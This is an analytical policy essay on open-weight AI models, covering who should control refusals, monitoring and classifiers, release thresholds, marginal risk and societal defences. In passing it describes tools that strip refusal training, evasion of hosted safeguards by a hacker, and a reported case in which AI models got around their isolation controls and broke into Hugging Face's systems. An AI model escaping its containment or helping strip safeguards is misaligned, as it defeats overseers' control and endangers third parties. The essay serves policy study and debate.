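Hartford is right that built-in rules get in the way of the user's own when the user wants something the model was trained to refuse, but the claim is too strong for rules that only add restrictions. A school that wants a model to avoid swearing can say so in the system prompt of an ordinary instruct model, and the existing refusals don't interfere. The moderator, however, needs the model to do something that training may have taught it to decline. A system prompt often can't override this, since the prompts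 in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments changed refusal rates only modestly.

However, the moderator only needs a model without the particular refusals that block her work, and it can still decline other requests. An instruct model whose developer trained it to refuse very little would do, and AISI's results suggest that such models already exist for cybersecurity. Someone with more skill and computing power could also start with a base model and write their own post-training data, including whatever refusals they wanted.

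Starting with a model that has no refusals may even make a user's own rules work less well. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones lies mainly in the weights. If refusal training teaches some of that ability, a model stripped of the training may refuse clumsily when the user asks for a few refusals back in the system prompt. This is only a guess, because they didn't test modified models.

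The argument for user control is stronger when the user wants to choose the model's character as well as its rules. An instruct model is trained to write as the Assistant, and a novelist may not want the Assistant's tidy paragraphs in her book. A base model will instead try to continue her draft in the draft's existing voice. This is a reason to use a base model, but not a modified instruct model, which still has the Assistant's manner.

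### An answering machine

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusal training, thinks critics read too much into the result. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." He calls the training "censorship". In his interview for Michigan Public, he compared AI to a search engine, which people can use in many ways, and said criminals use models because models are tools.

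He is right that removing refusals doesn't give a model a wish to do harm. But "answering machine" suggests something neutral, and Hunter described modified models with a "bubbly persona" that responded to a request about explosives with "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". Hunter worried about the effect of that encouragement on someone with no other social connections. His account fits what researchers have found about post-training. It gives a model an eager, helpful character as well as a set of refusals, so the eagerness stays if someone removes only the refusals.

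The comparison with a search engine also fails once a model can use tools. A search engine finds pages that somebody has already written, but a model connected to software that runs commands can also take actions. AISI ran open-weight models as agents that worked through simulated attacks on computer networks, choosing and carrying out one step after another.

Specialists disagree about modified models. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that they were "certainly problematic". Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusals provided the basis for tools like Weidmann's, said he felt "a bit torn".

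### Privacy, permanence and research

Supporters of the user's control also point to practical gains. AISI accepts several of them, though it warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a lasting risk. People can host an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to a particular task. They pay only for the computing, and the developer can't alter or retire the model.

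Privacy matters to all three people described above. The novelist has an unpublished manuscript, the analyst has a client's code, and the moderator has other people's messages. Hosted services may keep what users send, partly for safety reasons. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admits that this has hurt it with customers. If the model runs on a home machine, no other company has to hold the text. This advantage is smaller for the largest open models, because most people would have to rent a server to run them and trust its owner with the text.

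Permanence means that a model that worked last year will work the same way next year. A researcher can repeat an experiment on the same weights, and a business can build a product without worrying that a silent update will break it. As an example of what can happen on a hosted service, Lambert and Xu say that Anthropic reduced the capability of its most advanced model when people used it to improve somebody else's model. A developer can't do that to a copy on another person's disk, but it also can't repair a fault in that copy unless the owner installs a new version.

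AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own team's work on model transparency, are impossible without access to a model's weights. Researchers using only a chat window can't measure how a system prompt changes a model's activations or compare a base model with its instruct version layer by layer.

Lambert and Xu go further and say that openness makes AI safer, because more engineers can find and fix faults. They borrow the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The saying is about source code, which people can read in a way that nobody can read a model's weights, and the training data that might explain the weights is usually missing. Outsiders can still test and retrain the model, so the argument still applies, but less strongly than it does to ordinary software.

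An ordinary instruct model run locally with its safety training intact is just as private and just as permanent, so most users can get these gains without removing that training. Some research does need base or modified models for comparison.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The best recent example of dependence on a hosted service is the shutdown of Anthropic's two strongest models at the time, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to selected customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos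 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but nobody contests how quickly customers lost access.

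The suspension hurt people who defend computer systems, among others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry, where some firms had only begun to experiment with the models. Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the order to help open models, including those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

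On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company also agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies signed an open letter urging Washington to preserve open-weight models, arguing in part that they enable sovereignty, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia also has a commercial interest in these models because it sells the chips that many people use to run them.

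The episode is good evidence that a government can take away a hosted model within hours, for reasons its users never see. It is weaker evidence that users should depend on open models instead, because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout and the best open-weight alternatives were less capable. They were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to AISI's July analysis. The US government couldn't have switched off open-weight models that people had already downloaded, but for the same reason no one could withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous.

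Weidmann's larger worry is that only the powerful will have unrestricted models, which he told Michigan Public would "lock in power structure forever". The June events partly support him. Before Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public, the government let it supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A modified model on a laptop lets its owner ask what those institutions can ask, but they still have stronger models and far more computing power, so most of the difference in what they can do remains. Lambert and Xu make a more modest argument about power, that open-weight models give start-ups and universities an alternative to buying from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models can provide that alternative with their refusals intact.

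## The case for the developer's control

The privacy and permanence that users gain by running a model at home also stop its developer from noticing misuse or correcting mistakes. AISI calls the loss of these abilities permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July open letter whose signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta, supports open release but also acknowledges that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. People disagree about how much this matters, which depends partly on what monitoring and correction can achieve.

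### Six measures, before and after release

Usage monitoring means keeping records of requests and answers and searching them for signs of misuse. It can catch misuse that no single request reveals. For example, someone might ask one day how a factory's control software checks passwords, and the next day how to silence its alarms. Either question could come from a technician, but together they may suggest an intruder. After release, the developer has no records of how the model is used on other people's machines. A company that hosts the model can keep records, but only for its own customers.

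A classifier here is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that estimates how likely text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway. The company blocks anything that scores above a chosen level, which is hard to set because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests is dangerous. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity is even harder because many abilities are useful for both attack and defence.

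Developers can release classifiers along with weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay by Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, gives the example of OpenAI, which tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models into classifiers that apply a written policy. A business running a public chatbot may well install such a classifier, but someone who wants harmful output won't.

Account bans depend on the company knowing, at least roughly, who its users are. A banned user can open another account, but may need a new phone number or payment card, and the company can watch for the same behaviour again. An open-weight model running on a laptop has no accounts to ban, and a user banned by one hosting company can go to another or download the weights.

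Repair is the measure most like ordinary software maintenance. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting service. The company can then change the classifiers or the model itself for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working. Owners of most software want updates because flaws expose them to attack. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, however, the risk falls on other people, so those most likely to exploit the flaw have the least reason to install the fix.

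Some abilities help defenders but are dangerous if everyone has them, and a hosted service can offer these to vetted users only. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws. An open-weight developer can restrict access like this only before release. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control what people did with the model afterwards.

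A developer's last resort is to withdraw a model. A company that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Z.ai and the sites that host copies of GLM-5.3 could delete it, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

### A dangerous ability found in the first week

Suppose a developer launches a model on 1 March. On 8 March, an outside researcher finds that the model can work out how to take over a common type of water-pump controller, a capability the developer's tests missed. The table compares what the developer can do if it hosts the model with what it can do if it has released the weights.

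| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who has used the ability | Search a week of records | Ask hosting companies, which know only about their own customers |
| Stopping further use that day | Block related requests, suspend suspicious accounts or switch the model off | Take down its own copy and ask other sites to do the same |
| Correcting the model | Replace it for every user | Publish a new version, which owners may ignore |
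| Helping defenders | Keep the ability available to vetted engineers | Every owner of the first version already has the ability, including the engineers |
| What remains | Answers that users have already received | Those answers, and every copy of the first version |

Neither developer can undo what happened in the first week. The danger from the hosted model mostly ends when its developer acts, but the downloaded model stays dangerous until the water companies have fixed or replaced their controllers, which could take years. The water companies need to know about the problem, but everyone with a copy of the downloaded model could learn from a public warning what to try. The hosted model's developer can block the ability before giving the warning.

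The example favours hosting because it assumes that the company hears about the problem, takes it seriously and blocks the right requests. It also assumes that no other downloadable model has the same ability. If one does, switching off the hosted model achieves much less.

### What release costs the company, and what it brings in

The most obvious commercial loss is revenue, because a permissive licence lets other companies sell access to a model without paying its developer. In a small example, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using either developer's service. At the developers' advertised prices, one of its long simulated attacks would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Many things affect those prices, but a developer probably can't charge much more than the computing costs when rivals can sell the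 same model.

The developer also learns less about how people use its model when they run it privately. A hosted service's records can show which tasks customers bring, where the answers fail and which new kinds of misuse are appearing. From download counts and public complaints, the developer can learn little of this, and nothing about what users do if they deliberately conceal it.

Releasing a model's weights also puts the developer's reputation at risk. If somebody uses a modified version to commit a crime, the news will probably name the original model. The developer can reply that someone else altered it, but has no records to show what that person changed or whether the original would have refused. Companies that host their models also get bad publicity from misuse, but they can investigate it and announce what they have done.

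Developers still have good reasons to release weights. Open release can spread a company's technology to people and governments that would not use its hosted service. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents the company's open models as part of a programme to help allied countries build their own AI infrastructure. Outsiders also do useful work for free. Thinking Machines credits researchers with access to open weights for showing how shallow refusal training is, which closed developers also need to know. A popular open model may also bring Thinking Machines customers for Tinker, its service for adapting models.

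A developer can gain these benefits without giving away its best work. According to the analyst Dylan Patel, OpenAI built its open models only from publicly known components, which kept its more valuable methods private (Fortune, 2025). Releasing a model can also hinder competitors. In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board to propose releasing a model that could run on home computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through a lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison (2026).

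### A head start for defenders

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains what a company can do with the control it keeps. He published the post on his own site on 17 August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He says that earlier in the year OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to put them ahead of attackers. Since then, he says, other companies have released open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. He expected another release at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His link for that release leads to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

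The window is the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model with the same ability. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. Brockman gives organisations ten steps for securing their own systems with AI, and does not ask anyone to ban or delay open models. He thinks AI may eventually favour defence, partly because models can learn to write more secure code. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI later committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

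Anthropic's experience suggests that such a head start has some value. In April 2026, the company gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months after the announcement. But once a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and every affected organisation has to install it. Five months may be enough time for a web browser that updates itself but far too little for a water-pump controller.

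### The argument for a release threshold

Some people want to go further and keep the most dangerous models from open release, because release is irreversible. They argue that since a developer can't recall a released model or rely on its refusals, it has to judge the model as though all the safeguards were already gone. If the model could then help an ordinary person cause mass deaths, no later measure could make up for releasing it, so the developer should keep it on its own servers. The developer can still release the model later if defences improve.

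The line between models that can be released openly and those that can't could be drawn in several places. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A rule for open weights could use a similar test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which developers must show that a model is safe before making it more open. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced models, and perhaps giving weights only to verified users. Those weights would no longer be open in the usual sense, and any verified user's copy could still leak.

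Thinking Machines describes a more gradual path, in which a developer first offers a model to a few users through its own service, then to the public with monitoring, and may eventually publish the weights. Before that last step, it can let customers retrain the model on its servers without giving them a copy. A novelist could adapt a model to her own style this way, though she would lose the privacy of running it at home. The company could still monitor her use and revoke her access.

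To assess Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It then trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and measured their abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. These versions gave no help that existing open-weight models could not, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

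That is a sensible test of marginal risk, but it has a weakness if every developer uses it. Each release raises the baseline against which the next developer compares its own model, so one company's careless release can make an equally dangerous model look harmless. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases. A fixed threshold avoids both problems, but it may forbid a model even when anyone can already download an equivalent one. Thinking Machines partly recognises the difficulty. It says that matching existing models is not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling was easier to use or adapt for harm.

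Developers would need better evidence before anyone could apply either standard consistently. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they consider necessary. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should cover them.

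Opponents of a threshold would put the burden of proof on the regulator. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, with restrictions only where strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The clearest evidence of harm arrives after release, when a restriction can no longer recall the model. But delaying release also does harm that can't be undone. For example, a hospital that can't afford a hosted model may go without a tool that would have found a security flaw in its network.

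The right level of caution depends on the kind of harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still thinks that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have looked more like an acceleration of existing cybersecurity problems than a step change. He wrote this in late October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, and admits to being nervous about it. Anthropic is more worried about biology. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, it warns that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can often issue a fix within days, so a capability threshold makes more sense for biology than for most cyber abilities.

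### Objections to leaving control with the developer

Hosted safeguards also fail. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the September 2026 revelation that somebody had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a different kind of failure, in which the company's own models, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. The July letter adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

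These cases show that hosting a model doesn't make it safe. The difference in the worked example remains, because a company can still change or withdraw a hosted model. But it has to notice the failure and be willing to act, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for both. Theft would remove the difference, since a stolen copy of a closed model is as hard to recall as any download.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that tight control can hinder defenders. According to Axios, safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping the company investigate the attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Vetted access can prevent this only for defenders whom the model's developer has already approved.

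A second worry is that a few companies would hold too much power. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, and he asks for mandatory national rules with independent checks. He also says that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Public rules would make the companies more accountable, but customers would still depend on the companies, and the June shutdown showed that a government can cut customers off too.

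Restraint by one company may also achieve little if others don't hold back. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent, while infighting in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The objection applies most strongly to a developer whose model is no better than those already available to download. A company with a clear lead can still gain time by holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and it hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

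Closed laboratories have a commercial interest in this argument, because they sell access to models and free alternatives take customers from them. Anthropic denies that it wants protection from competition. It calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, says it has never advocated a ban, and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Whatever the motive, both limits would hold back some of its main competitors.

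Companies can also have a commercial interest in open release. It can win them users or weaken their rivals, as Altman's email suggests, and many signatories of the July letter sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more useful. AISI, which has no model to sell, warns about irreversible misuse but does not ask for a ban.

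## The case for meeting the danger outside the model

The arguments for user control and for developer control both assume that a model's refusals matter a great deal. Other researchers think refusals do little to stop anyone determined to cause harm, whether users or developers control those refusals. They would put more effort into defending the places where an attacker has to use a model's output, such as inboxes, banks, computer networks and the companies that make DNA.

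### Accidental and intentional harm

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023), in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, say that people expect the wrong thing from alignment. Their term covers methods that change the model's own behavior, including refusal training. Alignment works well against accidental harms. Before ChatGPT, a user could type "Two Muslims walked into a" and GPT-3 would continue with an offensive stereotype. Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days of its release because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Post-training largely solved this problem, which made it possible to offer chatbots to the public.

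Their claim about intentional harm rests on three premises:

- Serious attackers don't depend on a developer's permission. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to alter an open one.
- The open models already released are good enough for scams and disinformation, so stopping new releases wouldn't prevent either.
- People who misbehave casually, such as a teenager bullying a classmate, use finished products and lack the time or expertise to install and alter a model. Refusals do help against them, along with the company's other defences.

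Narayanan and colleagues conclude that society has to prepare for models that don't refuse requests and defend the places attackers target, such as social media and software code.

The first premise has held up well. The second is true of scams, but not of a group that wants help no open model can yet give, because that group gains only when somebody releases a more capable one. The third premise has weakened most. Applications such as LM Studio now let people run models at home without much expertise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for the research group Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, also notes that ordinary users don't have to alter a model themselves, since a skilled team can do it once and publish the result.

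Supporters of a release threshold can accept most of this argument, since they also expect refusals to fail. The two sides disagree about whether defences outside the model can become good enough in time.

### What a model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a deeper reason in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). Even if nobody could remove a model's refusals, the model would often lack the information it needed to refuse correctly. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

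*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man with limited skills who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. His requests resembled those of a professional testing a client's defences. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate work without knowing more about the user.

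But someone who read all of the man's sessions together might have learned more, and Narayanan and Kapoor count such monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the purpose, so a model should refuse to produce it. Cullen replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some measures belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow these exceptions, their position is closer to Cullen's than the papers' titles suggest.

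### Marginal risk

If refusals are unreliable, anyone deciding whether to release a model has to consider how much harm it would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud with search engines and older software, and 20 succeed. Another 1,000 attempt it with a new open-weight model as well, and 23 succeed. Then

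marginal risk = 23/1,000 − 20/1,000 = 3/1,000

Attributing all 23 successes to the model would overstate its effect nearly eightfold. But a difference this small is hard to detect. With only 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes over half the time. A study would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a small trial that finds no effect doesn't rule one out.

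The rate per attempt also leaves out how many people try and how much harm each success does. If the model makes the fraud so easy that 2,000 people try it instead of 1,000, successes rise from 20 to 46. And three extra successes would do far more harm if each released a virus than if each stole a password.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step framework and applied it to two kinds of misuse: using AI to find flaws in software, and using image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

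| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Companies use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Social media companies can remove the images |
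| Evidence of marginal risk | The researchers knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models | Open models have produced vast numbers of images, and non-experts can target a specific person |
| Ease of defending against new risks | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Difficult, because the models run on phones and laptops, but authorities can act against distribution |
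| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and improving models don't greatly help attackers | Misuse of models already released will continue, even if later ones have strong safeguards |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, although the missing steps didn't make the studies wrong.

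The judgement about software dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in its last row. Rescorla (2026) says in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. If he is right, one of those assumptions has failed and the assessment needs redoing. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or cover unforeseen risks.

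### Keeping the tools available

In their June 2026 article against banning open models, Lambert and Xu mostly discuss the harm a ban would do. American start-ups already build coding and legal products on open models, including Chinese ones. They argue that US restrictions would hurt those companies and push the rest of the world towards China's models. They accept that open models near the frontier are worth monitoring, but they don't say what to do if monitoring reveals a serious danger. By October, Lambert had become less confident about cyber risk.

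*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe* (Saxe, 2026) gives a fuller account of how defenders could gain an advantage over attackers. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools, how, and how fast. Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

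Defenders may also have more to gain from AI than attackers. Saxe says a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so AI adds less to what it can do. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. He argues that attackers don't automatically benefit, since AI able to help with deception has been widely available for years without transforming criminals' operations.

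Saxe therefore wants companies with closed models to offer their best cyber abilities widely, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. OpenAI, by contrast, first released such abilities only to trusted defenders. He expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where specialist teams would watch and block them, and to use open ones instead. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He concedes that this would help attackers, but worries more about Chinese-controlled models running commands on the servers that other countries depend on.

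Saxe's point about skilled attackers doesn't cover unskilled ones. The man in Uren's account could not have broken into 14 companies so easily without AI, and people like him may gain more from it than an expert team does. Having many defenders helps only if most of them use the tools, because an attacker can pick an organisation that doesn't.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for societal resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on aligning models or limiting their spread. Their portfolio includes alignment, but they call resilience "the most neglected component today". They also announced a research organisation, STABL, whose work will include resilience.

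*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than 100 other contributors, supports this view. It made resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, on the grounds that growing misuse had shown prevention to be insufficient. It still recommends work on prevention, including for open-weight models.

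### Four kinds of defence

In cybersecurity, the priority is to fix flaws faster. Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, and with free software that many systems rely on but no large company maintains. Developers could also use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. One team used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a widely used program, in one such language, Rust, in less than two weeks. But engineers can't easily review so much new code, so it isn't yet clear how much security these rewrites add. Saxe adds simpler measures, such as removing out-of-date software and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

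Screening DNA orders targets a physical step in making a biological weapon. Companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories can check each requested sequence for signs of a dangerous organism before making it. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends screening globally, because a buyer refused in one country could otherwise order from another. Rescorla would add controls on precursor materials and efforts to detect people trying to obtain them. He also warns that AI might help someone design a variant that is harder to detect, so the checks would have to improve.

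Fraud controls apply when a victim is about to send money. In 2025, a mother paid $15,000 after hearing a fake of her daughter's voice say she was in legal trouble. Phone companies can verify that a call comes from the number shown, and phones could warn people more clearly about unverified calls. Neither measure will stop a caller who claims to have lost her phone and borrowed another. Rescorla expects no complete solution, since fraudsters were already good at such scams without AI.

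Policing targets what people do, whichever tools they use. Operation Endgame, an international campaign against cybercrime, recently took down 106 servers and domains used to spread malicious software, and Dutch police cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Criminals often rebuild, and Uren notes that one service disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, while another returned within three months. He compares the work to mowing a lawn because it has to be repeated, but rebuilding takes criminals time and makes them trust each other less.

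All of these measures also work against people who use no AI, or who use a stolen or foreign model. This is an advantage over refusals, and much of the spending would be worthwhile even if nobody released another open model.

### Whether defence can keep up

Defence takes time and money, and the people who pay for it often had no say in the release that made it necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers should bear some of that cost, but say the law has no way to make them do so. Public funding would help, as Rescorla suggests, but organisations such as hospitals would still need staff to install the fixes.

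He also expects attackers to find many flaws before defenders can patch them, because both have similar tools. Mozilla did find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Mythos, but it had early access that most organisations lacked.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's own account of technological change makes the problem harder. They think the speed of human and organisational change, more than the capability of models, limits how fast AI transforms society. If so, the same limits will slow defence. A hospital may need years of budgets and approvals to replace its software, while a small criminal group needs none. They could answer that attackers face friction too, which Saxe's observation about deception partly supports. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

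The case is harder to make for biological attacks, because one successful attack could spread far beyond its target, and Anthropic warns that defence could take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information was not the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, grow cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the pathogen. Rescorla is less reassured, because many of the materials are easy to get and AI might help people learn the difficult laboratory techniques.

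He still concludes that defence has to happen mostly in the physical world, because people who want such weapons won't obey restrictions on models. His argument is persuasive for models anyone can already download, but it doesn't show that a developer should release a more dangerous model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

Here too, small risks can add up over many releases. If ten releases each add three successes per 1,000 attempts, the total rises from 20 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk first. Supporters of marginal analysis can accept such a limit, or keep comparing new models with the same early baseline. They can also reply that defences improve. If better fraud checks halved the success rate, the 50 would fall to 25, which is still more than the original 20.

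*Beyond the Binary* argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern advanced AI, not replace them. Tse and colleagues include both in their framework. They would judge a model's abilities against society's capacity to withstand misuse at the time of release, so better defences could make a more capable model acceptable. But a developer can't publish weights only where defences are good. A model that one country can withstand may help someone attack another country whose hospitals run software nobody has patched for years.

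## Whether an unconditioned model is more useful

People lose more from a rule against unconditioned models if they gain a lot from using them. The gains differ between base models, which have had no post-training, and modified models, which have had only their refusals removed. Most of the experiments compare base models with instruct models, and their results often don't apply to modified models.

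### Variety

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four instruct versions trained from it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One instruct version was Meta's own, and the other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe.

The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The instruct versions strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were far more even. By the researchers' measure, the instruct versions' answers were about ten or more times as far from an even spread. When asked for ten numbers in a row, every instruct version most often gave ten different numbers, which happens in only about one in 650 truly random runs. The base model most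 often produced three repeats, as truly random runs do.

The next test used games in which predictable players are at a disadvantage. In rock paper scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities and counter its most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to choose. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the larger models.

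| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Ordinary software can generate random numbers, so these results matter mostly for agents that bargain or compete, whose opponents could exploit a predictable choice.

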